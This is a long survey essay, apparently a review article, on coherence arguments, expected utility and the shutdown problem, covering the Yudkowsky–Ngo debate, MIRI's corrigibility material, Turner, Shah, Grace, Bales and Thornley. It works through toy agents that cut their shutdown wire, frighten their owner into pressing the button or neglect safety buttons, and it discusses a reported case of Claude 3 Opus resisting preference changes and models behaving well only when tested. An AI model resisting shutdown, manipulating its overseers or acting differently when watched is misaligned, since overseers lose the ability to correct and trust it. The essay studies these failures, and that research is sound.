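The evidence from evolution has limits too. Ngo pointed out that our ancestors had to survive all day in a dangerous world, and that each generation had to relearn nearly everything. These conditions rewarded general ability in a way that training on maths problems may not. Yudkowsky accepted both facts but not Ngo's conclusion. Ngo also argued that people's goals and ways of reasoning vary a good deal with culture, so the first AI systems to surpass us might not fit the consequentialist pattern well either.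 Yudkowsky replied that such irregularities begin to fade among the most brilliant people, such as von Neumann, who helped develop the theory of utility. But von Neumann is one person, and many brilliant people have had no interest in utility functions.

### Why the danger would lie in the plan

Yudkowsky argues that if training produces a superb planner, it could be dangerous even if it had no desires or only gave advice, though many people would feel safer with such a planner. He asks people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that has no beliefs or ambitions but emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. If that output is a design for microscopic machines that kill the programmers, the time machine will emit it. He says it is "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers" that killing the programmers would produce more paperclips.

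The idea grew out of a story he never published, in which time travel was possible but history had to be consistent. The traveller had to live through exactly the experiences that would lead him to go back and cause them. Although nobody in the story wanted the people who had built the time machine dead, the time loop killed them, because otherwise they would have stopped him from going.

Ngo proposed a planner that only describes what would work in hypothetical situations, without trying to bring about any consequences. Yudkowsky granted that this might be noticeably less dangerous, but argued that someone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical and then follow its advice, which might be the same plan a goal-driven agent would have carried out. He saw no obvious difference between a system sending DNA sequences to a laboratory itself and a person copying them from its screen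 into an email.

Soares imagines a plan for getting rich by founding a company that works nearly every time. To be that reliable, the plan must include many ways to deal with competitors and recover from other setbacks. Such methods can serve almost any goal, so someone who knows only that a plan will work can infer that its parts serve the same goal, but not what that goal is.

The time machine shows that an output can be deadly even if no malice or mind produced it. But the output is deadly because the machine ranks futures by paperclips alone and can reach nearly any of them. If it ranked futures by the paperclips made while everyone stayed alive and able to switch it off, it would produce a different output. Real systems can also reach fewer futures than the time machine. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the time machine could in effect buy winning lottery tickets, while a superintelligence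 could do so only by rigging the lottery.

To apply the analogy to real AI, we therefore have to predict that systems will search widely enough to find the deadly plans and that training will leave them ranking those plans highly. Ngo doubted that this would hold for systems only somewhat more capable than people. He wondered whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

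### Why correction goes against the grain

A plan that works in many circumstances has to get around obstacles, and a person trying to stop it is an obstacle. In Soares's laser analogy, the beam must refocus in fog and change direction around mirrors to hit a distant target. Shutting the system down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goals is like putting up a mirror. Developers want a plan that compensates for every disturbance except these two.

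MIRI restated the argument in the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces three passages from them. MIRI argues that corrigibility is "anti-natural" because a mind can use the same kind of thinking to get around a programmer's restrictions as it uses to get around a technical problem.

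According to the resources, most goals also give an agent a reason to keep them. You would refuse a pill that would make you want to murder people, even though you would be glad you had taken it once it took effect. Similarly, a system that wants as many titanium cubes as possible should want to keep that goal, because there will be more cubes if a capable agent keeps trying to make them.

### The shutdown button in numbers

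Suppose a robot is painting a house. Its utility is 10 if it finishes and 0 if the owner presses its shutdown button first. There is a 30% chance that she will, perhaps because she dislikes the colour. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected utility is (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7. If it cuts the button's wire, it is sure to finish, but the delay lowers its utility by 1, leaving 10 − 1 = 9. The robot therefore cuts the wire, even though it values only finishing the house and places no value on staying switched on for its own sake.

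The obvious remedy is to give the robot some utility for shutting down. Suppose it can also frighten the owner into pressing the button, again at a cost of 1 point. Its options then look like this, with the best one in bold:

| Utility if it finishes | Utility if it shuts down | Leave the button alone | Cut the wire | Frighten the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7 | **9** | −1 |
| 10 | 12 | 10.6 | 9 | **11** |
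| 10 | 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 6 (it spills the paint) | 10 | 7.2 | 5 | **9** |
| 14 (it finds a spray gun) | 10 | 12.8 | **13** | 9 |

If shutdown is worth 12 points, the robot frightens its owner into pressing the button. At 10 points, the two outcomes are worth the same and the robot leaves the button alone, but only until how well it expects to paint changes. If it spills its paint and expects to do a worse job, it prefers to shut down, and if it finds a spray gun, it goes back to cutting the wire. MIRI raises the same objection to proposals to scale the two utilities to match.

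Soares and colleagues studied a subtler remedy in their 2015 paper on corrigibility. It is called utility indifference, and it recalculates the payment for shutting down instead of fixing it in advance. Let N be the utility from the task, S the utility from shutting down, and a whatever the robot does before the owner decides whether to press. The robot's overall utility U is

- N, if she doesn't press the button;
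- S + θ(a), if she does, where θ(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

E[…] means the expected value, given what comes after the bar. The correction term θ(a) raises or lowers the shutdown payment until it equals, on average, what the robot would expect if nobody pressed the button. If p is the chance of a press, then

E[U | a] = (1 − p) × E[N | no press, a] + p × (E[S | press, a] + θ(a)) = E[N | no press, a].

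The chance of a press has dropped out of the calculation, so the robot gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely. This holds even after it spills the paint, because the spill lowers the reward for shutting down along with the value of carrying on.

But the robot now chooses as if nobody will ever press the button, which creates a new problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that rain will spoil the paint, making the finished house worth 2 points instead of 10. The robot expects 6 on average. It can give up 1 point to install a siren that will scare the owner into pressing the button if it rains. With the siren in place, no press means no rain, so E[N | no press] is 10, or 9 after subtracting the point for the siren. The robot prefers 9 to 6, so it installs the siren, even though the siren doesn't keep the house dry. MIRI describes such an agent as terrifying its user after every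 setback because it can then reason as if setbacks never happen.

The robot also has no reason to maintain its button. If the wire comes loose and fixing it would lose the robot a tenth of a point, the robot doesn't fix it, because a working button makes a difference only when someone presses it. For the same reason, it wouldn't put buttons on any robots it built to help with the painting. It may shut down when told to, but it fails the requirements to repair broken safety measures and to pass them on to new systems.

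These calculations are exact for the agents they describe, but they rule out only particular designs. MIRI held workshops on the problem for mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a really good solution. MIRI acknowledges that these efforts are far from exhausting the possibilities, and that people have put much more work into string theory.

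### A proof about fixed preferences

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proved a more general result in a very simple model. An agent moves between states for ten steps and receives a reward that depends on where it ends up. Suppose the states are a kitchen, a library and a garage. At the start, a person is about to replace the agent's policy, its rule for choosing moves, with one that leads to the kitchen. The agent can allow this, or disable the correction and go to any of the three. Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to the new policy if at least one of its optimal policies allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

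If the reward depends only on the room, strict corrigibility is impossible. If the agent likes the kitchen best, it can get there with or without the correction, so disabling the correction is also optimal. If it likes another room best, it has to disable the correction. People would want to be able to send the agent to any of the rooms. But it is weakly corrigible to all three corrections only if it values the rooms equally, and then it has no reason to do anything in particular.

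The reward might also depend on whether the person corrected the agent. The agent could then finish in the kitchen after a correction or in any of the three rooms without one, which makes four possible endings. If we shuffle any reward function's values among these endings in every possible way, allowing the correction is strictly best in at most a quarter of the cases. With n rooms, the share is at most 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as the agent's options grow.

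An agent can be strictly corrigible to all three corrections in this version if it values every corrected ending above every uncorrected one. But if the person will correct the agent only when it manipulates her into doing so, an agent with those values will manipulate her. Turner concludes that no fixed ranking of the endings gives us what we want in both situations. An agent that always allows correction but never seeks it would need preferences over final states that violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

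Turner's assumptions limit what this proves. He assumed that the correction is the same whatever the agent does. If the agent can influence which correction it gets, it has less reason to avoid being corrected and more reason to steer people towards a correction that suits it. He also found that a reward that depends on how the whole environment works can avoid the dilemma in a narrow range of cases. He has since added a warning against the misconception that reward functions specify an AI system's goals. On his later view, rewards shape a system during training, but the system need not want them. The proof applies to agents that maximize a fixed reward over final states, and trained AI systems may not be such agents.

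### The case as restated in 2025

Modern developers train their systems instead of writing down utility functions, and much of the 2025 material is about what training is likely to produce. MIRI expects a system trained to act corrigibly to learn a rough substitute for corrigibility, which looks right in training but fails as the system becomes more capable. A system trained on human writing might also imitate a corrigible assistant without being corrigible. Since corrigibility is meant as a safeguard in unfamiliar situations, a substitute that works only in familiar ones is of little use. MIRI thinks that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably undermine one or both.

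Testing may not reveal the problem in time. MIRI asks us to imagine testing whether our colleague Bob should be dictator of our country by first letting him play dictator of a town. He may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and could still throw him out. Similarly, developers can safely test an AI system only while it has no realistic chance of taking over, but they most need to know how it will behave when it has that chance.

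MIRI now wishes it had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem". The shutdown button stands for a single yes-or-no answer from a person, and the hard part is building an agent that lets such answers change what it wants. The agent might remove the mechanism that lets people change it, or manipulate them into giving answers that are easy to satisfy. It might also predict what their answers will eventually be and then ignore their protests, a problem known as fully updated deference.

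According to the LessWrong post, an earlier draft of the resources said that the real reason MIRI was so confident the problem is hard was the technical intuitions it gained from this research. MIRI reasons that if there were a natural way for a mind to accept correction, some trace of it would probably have turned up in simple models. MIRI is arguing by analogy from small models built on utility functions to large trained networks. Repeated failure in the small models is some evidence that the real problem is hard, but much weaker evidence if real systems don't resemble those models.

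MIRI also points to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed, and says that well-informed people had predicted this in the 2000s. In the comments on the post, one critic replied that researchers had since found similarly capable models that didn't behave this way. The critic complained that MIRI counts resistance as confirmation but dismisses cooperation by saying the models aren't yet clever enough. A defender answered that a clever model would recognise the test and see that open resistance was pointless, so its good behaviour there would be weak evidence. But if that is right, resistance in the same kind of test is weak evidence too, and MIRI can't rely on the Claude 3 Opus result.

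Other commenters disputed the use of expected utility theory. One argued that its axioms describe people, companies, states and language models poorly, partly because they ignore the effort that thinking takes. Another compared the theory to Newton's account of gravity, which physicists still use although it isn't fully accurate. The reply was that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, but nobody has comparable rules for when a mind will behave like a utility maximizer.

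## The view that maximising utility does not by itself predict behaviour

Yudkowsky's argument about waste implies that a machine much cleverer than we are will look like a maximiser of expected utility. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepted this but argued that it tells us almost nothing about how the machine will behave, because anything, even a broken robot, maximises some utility function. So if all we know about a system is that it maximises expected utility, we can't infer that it will gather resources or protect its off switch.

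### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Let h be the history, meaning everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Shah defines a utility function U:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 at every step. Any other behaviour scores 0 at least once, so the robot maximises U. The same goes for a program that always picks the option starting with the letter A, and for one that follows a huge table of randomly generated responses.

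The definition needs a small change if the robot's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose its battery will last for ten twitches. If it spent one step plugging itself in, it would lose a point but could then twitch a hundred more times, so twitching straight away would no longer be the best policy. We can fix this by making U give 0 at every step after the robot first departs from its actual behaviour.

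The victim of a money pump can also count as coherent. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes a trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. He may want a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If having the right item at each moment is worth 3 pence to him, the trades bring him 9 pence of value for 3 pence, a gain of 6. Keeping the apple throughout would have gained him only 3, since it was the right item only at the third moment. Ordinary people have preferences like this. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) notes that an airline hasn't exploited you just because you paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home.

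Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem permits all this because it doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome, which can be a whole history of the universe. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, so when the result of every action is certain, they require little more than a ranking without cycles. We can always construct such a ranking by putting whatever the agent did at the top.

Shah calls behaviour goal-directed if it intuitively seems aimed at achieving something. Since every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed, coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directedness. This matters because the usual reasons to fear utility maximisers are reasons to fear systems with goals. Omohundro, for example, assumes that AI systems have goals when he argues that they will protect themselves. People who worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to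 catastrophe are also assuming a system with goals. Without that assumption, a small error may do little harm. If U mistakenly gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which you stub your toe, the worst result is that you stub your toe.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because part of it could predict the future extremely well without affecting what the robot does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about robot builders and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences. Shah also grants that a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because any function it can represent explicitly must be fairly simple.

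### When two situations count as the same

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) looked for a definition of coherence that would rule out some behaviour. The axioms concern what an agent would choose at a single moment, but an observer sees a series of choices over time. To apply the axioms to that series, we have to decide what the agent is choosing between. The options could be entire histories of the world, in which case Shah's construction makes any behaviour coherent, or they could be states of the world at a single instant.

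Suppose Omohundro's traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, although she could have stayed put each time. Let F, J and B be the values, in dollars, that she places on being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. Her choices imply that

J > F + 50, B > J + 50 and F > B + 50.

If we add these up, we get 0 > 150, which is impossible. So if she values only states, she is incoherent.

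But Ngo points out that she never returns to exactly the same state. She is older and perhaps sunburnt, and she remembers the trip. If we call this new state F′, the last condition becomes F′ > B + 50, and the contradiction disappears. It returns only if we say that sunburn and memories don't count. People usually agree about which details count. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, your friends will think you inconsistent, even though you now remember having refused. But no axiom requires an AI system to ignore the details that we ignore. The same difficulty arose with Broome's Maurice, who would choose home over Rome but not over climbing.

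Valuing only states also excludes many normal goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No single instant contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Limits on the time and resources an AI service may use are also hard to express as preferences about single instants.

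Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the broad argument.

### Restricting what utility can depend on

Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that they never meant utility functions like Shah's. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, say that coherence is about utility over specific things, and that coherence in this sense rules out some behaviour. In their model, each action leads to a known next state, and only the final state has value. They prove that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all final states are equally good.

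Suppose, for example, that in the last hour of the day a delivery van can either stay where it is or drive between the depot and the shop. Its software always sends it to the other place. Driving from the depot to the shop is optimal only if the shop is at least as good a place to finish as the depot, and driving from the shop to the depot is optimal only if the depot is at least as good as the shop. So the policy is optimal only if the two are equally good places to finish.

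This is a real constraint, but we can apply it only if we know the whole policy. Someone who watches the van on just one evening and sees it drive to the shop can conclude that the shop is the better place to finish. The constraint also disappears if driving can be valuable in itself, because then we can reward every step the software takes. One reader of the post asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have a utility function of the restricted kind. A plausible answer is that people will want AI systems for long projects, which require steering towards a distant result. But that is a prediction about how people will use AI, so it doesn't follow from the axioms. A system could also care about both a distant result and how it gets there. For example, it might want to finish a report without lying to anyone.

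Another option is to measure waste in resources such as money, fuel or time, and to call an agent incoherent if it could have got the same result with less. This works well for a bacterium, which needs its energy to find food. But it assumes that the agent doesn't care how it uses its resources. If the traveller enjoys the ride, she hasn't wasted $150.

We might also expect AI systems to have simple utility functions. Bales suggests that these may be easier to compute with, or that successful agents may generally favour simplicity. Assuming simplicity would rule out a function that lists thousands of arbitrary twitches. But the program that always picks the option starting with A maximises a function that takes one line to write. To exclude this program, we must also assume that the function concerns results in the world, which is close to assuming that the program has a goal.

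### Goals as the best way to predict a system

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks Shah misses a connection. You can always describe a system as a utility maximiser, but doing so isn't always a good idea. Suppose you had to send someone a program that predicts the twitching robot. The program could print "twitch" over and over, or it could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick whichever one leads to what actually happens. The second version would be much longer and no more accurate.

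With a chess program, by contrast, you could predict the next move by working through the code with pencil and paper, but you will usually do better by asking what you would play if you wanted to win. Fernandez proposes that a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a utility maximiser is your best way of predicting it. His second definition depends less on the observer: a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximiser. The choice of programming language changes the program's length by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues use a similar idea to compare agents and devices.

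Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This objection works against the version based on what is best for a particular observer. It is weaker against the version based on program length, since an engineer's description of a laptop may not mention goals. But a mouse would probably count as goal-directed on either version, and mice aren't dangerous. How dangerous a system is depends on what its goal is and how good it is at reaching it.

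Another commenter noted that the definition gives little help with a new design. To find out whether a utility maximiser is the best model of a system, we would first have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could probably see directly whether it would deceive us. Fernandez expects that treating systems more intelligent than us as maximisers will be the best way to predict most of them. That would connect intelligence with goals, but he left the argument for later.

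### Pressure from waste

Katja Grace, who wrote most of the AI Impacts page on coherence arguments, objects that Shah considers only what coherence logically implies. She argues that coherence could make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules nothing out. She also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can explain its behaviour, since coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has.

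In Grace's example, an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week for a membership with morning classes that you can't attend. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to things. But suppose it really wants you to have money and a gym membership, preferably a good one, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

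It isn't obvious that preferences exist separately from behaviour. Grace compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

Grace thinks agents that become more coherent will usually become more goal-directed too. If an agent will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it wanted. Likewise, a company that replaces its chief executive every few months, each time with someone who reverses the last one's policies, would achieve more by keeping any one of those executives.

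The pressure may be weak, though. Grace notes that people still make the choices Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, the likely loss is big enough to be worth the trouble, and the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent. Any of these conditions might fail for the gym program. For example, it may never compare the three offers, or it may have no way to change how it weighs them.

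Ngo's main objection was that Grace never says what internal preferences are. He compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they run out. We can prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Shah objected that Grace's argument may explain how an agent with weak, conflicting goals comes to pursue them more strongly, but not how a system without goals would acquire any. Grace agreed that the pressure to pursue goals more strongly probably doesn't affect a system that has none.

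### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

Grace herself raised another difficulty with the argument. Even if an incoherent agent notices that it is losing money, it may not regard the loss as bad. The coffee drinker lost three pennies, but she approved of each swap. It isn't clear why she should trust her dislike of losing money more than the preferences that made her pay.

Grace illustrates this with an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, or make the same swaps in reverse. By repeating these swaps it can reach any sum of money, so in a sense it is indifferent between all sums. An agent in this position has no more reason to become coherent than to become less so.

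Bales adds that becoming coherent can look like a loss. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor's preferences consistent, it has to drop or reverse one of these three. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its own preferences the successor would be paying for a worse outcome.

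These cases are hard partly because all of the agent's preferences in them have equal authority. If the gym program compares whole courses of action as well as single offers, and gives more weight to the comparison between whole courses, then it has a reason to change. Whether it compares and weighs options this way depends on its design. Grace suspects that in practice incoherent creatures often do want to reform, but doubts that they always should by their own standards.

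Outside pressure acts on an agent whether or not it minds its losses. Developers may retrain a system that wastes money, or competitors may drive it out of business. Yudkowsky has replied to Shah that even if a system could in principle love running in circles, training that grades its results would remove the habit. Similarly, in a pretend stock market, schoolchildren who only want the prices to show funny numbers would trade very wastefully, but they would soon run out of money, and the few who traded sensibly would then set most of the prices.

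This seems to be the best reply to Shah, since developers do train many AI agents by rewarding results. But it relies on an extra assumption about how people train AI, which is what Shah said the argument needed. Outside pressure also pushes a system towards whatever its trainers reward, which isn't always coherence. Grace describes an AI assistant that values red balls more on Tuesdays. This is coherent, but if you have just refused to pay $13 for a red ball and it buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you will want to change it anyway.

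### Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks the case for expecting utility maximisation into three premises:

- Exploitability: if an agent violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI won't be open to exploitation of this kind.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

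The first two premises, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, imply that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, whatever goes on inside it. The third premise makes this conclusion useful, but Bales rejects all three.

The argument from exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent will not accept any risk of some disaster, however small. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, and the same to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1% or 0.0001%. This may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the disaster might otherwise have happened. An AI system might have such preferences if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Such a system wouldn't be easy to cheat. If a stranger promised infinite benefits in return for £100, it could reasonably suspect a lie and look for a better way to use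 the money. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacks completeness instead, though Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict an AI system's behaviour. The objection about continuity is probably the least serious of Bales's objections, since he thinks we could give up continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

The usual argument for Avoidance is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI competent, and that exploitable systems are less competent. Bales replies that successful organisations can be exploitable. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and rank three plans:

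| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are circular, but companies keep using majority votes, presumably because the benefits outweigh the drawbacks or because hardly anyone exploits the circularity. The comparison with AI is limited, because developers can retrain an AI system but a company can't rewrite its directors' preferences.

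Bales argues more generally that being exploitable does little harm unless someone knows about the flawed preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and is able to. Even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can fall for lies or give in to threats. Making a system's preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching it about finance, which might protect its money better. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when the system distinguishes many possible states of the world. It can use approximations, but these leave some inconsistencies. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of being completely immune to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits.

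He rejects Informativeness because, as Shah argues, any behaviour maximises some utility function. This is the most damaging objection, because it would hold even if every axiom had a perfect money pump and AI systems avoided them all. We can make the theory informative only by adding assumptions about what AI systems value and believe, and we would need evidence for those.

Bales thinks a weaker argument may still hold. Concern about exploitation will probably push AI systems towards behaving like utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. Under some assumptions about goals, this could have worrying consequences. If a system valued every game of chess it won, with no limit on how many or when, it would have reason to stay in operation and acquire more computers. But that prediction depends mostly on the assumption about the system's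 goals. Bales suggests that learning which goals AI systems are likely to have may tell us more than expected utility theory, and that we should use several kinds of model.

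## The view that an agent can leave options unranked and so accept shutdown

Bales doubts that advanced AI will avoid every kind of exploitation. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on the shutdown problem, objects to the case for expected utility on different grounds. He argues that an agent can avoid waste without maximising expected utility, because it can leave some options unranked. He would like developers to build agents that don't rank running for a long time against running for a short time, since such agents have no reason to resist being switched off.

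### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, and concluded that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect expected utility to lists of axioms, but neither concerns what an agent loses by breaking an axiom. Dutch book arguments do show a guaranteed loss, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences.

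Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, comes closest because it is about dominated strategies. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Its proof represents each policy as a list of numbers, and without completeness there are no such numbers.

Money-pump arguments are meant to supply the missing step, but they aren't theorems because they depend on assumptions about how an agent makes a series of choices. Completeness is especially important because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it.

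### A money pump for unranked options

Suppose Mina owns a guitar with a good case. She prefers the guitar with its case (A+) to the guitar alone (A), but has no preference between either of these and a certain bicycle (B). No utility function fits her preferences, because B would have to be worth the same as both A+ and A, while A+ was worth more than A.

A trader offers her B for A+. She doesn't prefer either, so she may accept. He then offers her A for B, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the guitar without its case, although she could have kept the case by refusing to trade.

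Her preferences don't force her to make these swaps. She could stop at the bicycle, and the trader would only have exchanged a bicycle for a guitar. Thornley proposes a rule that makes sure she stops in time, which is that she never chooses an option she strictly disprefers to one she turned down earlier. Once Mina has given up A+, the rule forbids A but lets her keep B.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can keep X, or give it up for a later choice between Y and Z. She will give up X only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. The rule could make her act against her preferences only if it forbade Y for being worse than X and left her with Z, which she likes even less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would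 also be worse than X, so she would have kept X.

Mina can also lose out by refusing to trade. Suppose she holds A and the trader will give her B for A and then A+ for B. If she refuses the first swap, she misses out on the case. A complete rule therefore has to cover future trades as well as past ones, and exclude any plan whose outcome is worse than that of another available plan. Sami Petersen worked out a formal rule like this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and proved that an agent with incomplete preferences can follow it without pursuing dominated strategies, so Mina can avoid waste even though she lacks preference coherence.

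### Whether the dispute is about a definition

Yudkowsky replied that Thornley had confused theorems about representing preferences with theorems about coherence. He also offered an argument for completeness. Whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no grounds to object. He said that adding this argument to Wald's theorem gives at least one coherence theorem.

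Thornley answered that an agent following his rule would object. Mina has no preference between B and A, but she refuses A after giving up A+. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and compared Thornley's argument to pointing out that nobody can exploit a rock. Thornley replied that a rock is the wrong example because we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete.

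Part of this dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. Wald's theorem is one if the term covers any result that connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but not if the term requires a proof that every agent without a utility function risks a dominated strategy. Under either definition, Thornley seems to be right, given his assumptions, that Mina doesn't have to lose her guitar case.

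Another commenter observed that Thornley drops one condition on preferences but in exchange makes substantial assumptions, namely that the agent has foresight, knows what offers are coming, and follows a special rule. Thornley agreed. The commenter also thought that an agent with a single preferential gap would hardly differ from an ordinary utility maximiser. Thornley agreed again, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many might behave very differently.

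### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson knows the simple pump doesn't force anyone to lose. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he constructs one that does, provided the agent ignores what it has already turned down. Suppose Mina has the guitar without its case and knows she will get up to four offers. If she accepts any of the first three, the trading ends.

1. Pay £1 and keep the guitar.
2. Pay £2 and keep the guitar.
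3. Swap the guitar for the bicycle.
4. Swap the guitar for the bicycle and pay £1, or keep the guitar for free.

She has no preference between the guitar and the bicycle, and a difference of a pound or two doesn't create one, so she might choose either option at the last offer. If she refuses the third offer, she might get the bicycle but lose £1, which is worse than getting the bicycle for free. Refusing can't lead to anything she prefers to the bicycle, so she should accept if she is cautious. At the second offer, she is then in effect choosing between the guitar less £2 and the bicycle, and might take either.

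If she refuses the first offer, she may end up with the guitar less £2, which is worse than the guitar less £1, and she can't end up with anything she prefers. So the cautious choice is to pay £1. But she could have kept the guitar for free by refusing every offer.

Thornley's rule blocks this reasoning at the last step. If Mina reaches the fourth offer, she has already turned down a free bicycle, so she won't pay £1 for the same bicycle and will keep the guitar. Similarly, after refusing to pay £1 at the first offer, she won't pay £2 at the second. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the free guitar or the free bicycle, so she has no reason to pay.

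Gustafsson rejects rules like this because he thinks rational choice should depend only on the options that are still open. By the fourth offer, the free bicycle is gone, and he regards turning it down as a sunk cost. This is a reasonable view of what rationality requires, but people who want to predict or design AI systems need to know how agents will or could behave. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that an agent can make a plan and stick to it whether or not philosophers consider that rational. So Gustafsson's argument would be a problem for Thornley's proposal only if developers couldn't train agents to stick to plans, or if the agents later stopped doing so.

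### Whether the agent would close its own gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences would gain by closing them. They picture such an agent as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and a veto. One member of Mina's committee prefers the guitar, with or without its case, to the bicycle, and another prefers the bicycle to the guitar either way. Both would rather have the guitar with its case than without it.

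Suppose she holds the guitar alone, and could swap it for the bicycle and then the bicycle for the guitar with its case. The first part vetoes the first swap, and if she had the bicycle, the second part would veto the second swap. Both parts would be better off if they agreed in advance to allow both swaps. If the offers are uncertain, they can agree to accept each one with a probability chosen so that the bicycle is as likely as before but the guitar is more likely to come with its case. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents like this will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences.

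Thornley replied that the gain comes from giving up a short-sighted veto, not from completing the preferences. If Mina looks ahead, she sees that the two swaps together get her the case, and she makes both without any commitment. If she doesn't, she won't notice what she missed and has no reason to change.

This reply leaves out pressure from outside. A developer or a training process might notice losses that a short-sighted agent overlooks. Thornley accepts this, but argues that completing the agent's preferences may be a poor remedy. Suppose a short-sighted agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, picking B would have led to a later offer of A+. The other half, picking A would have led to an offer of B+, an improved version of B. The agent misses an improvement with probability

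0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so making it always choose A or always choose B doesn't help. If the first situation arises 60% of the time, a developer can reduce the figure to 40% by making the agent always choose B. To get it lower, they have to teach the agent to look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead no longer needs complete preferences.

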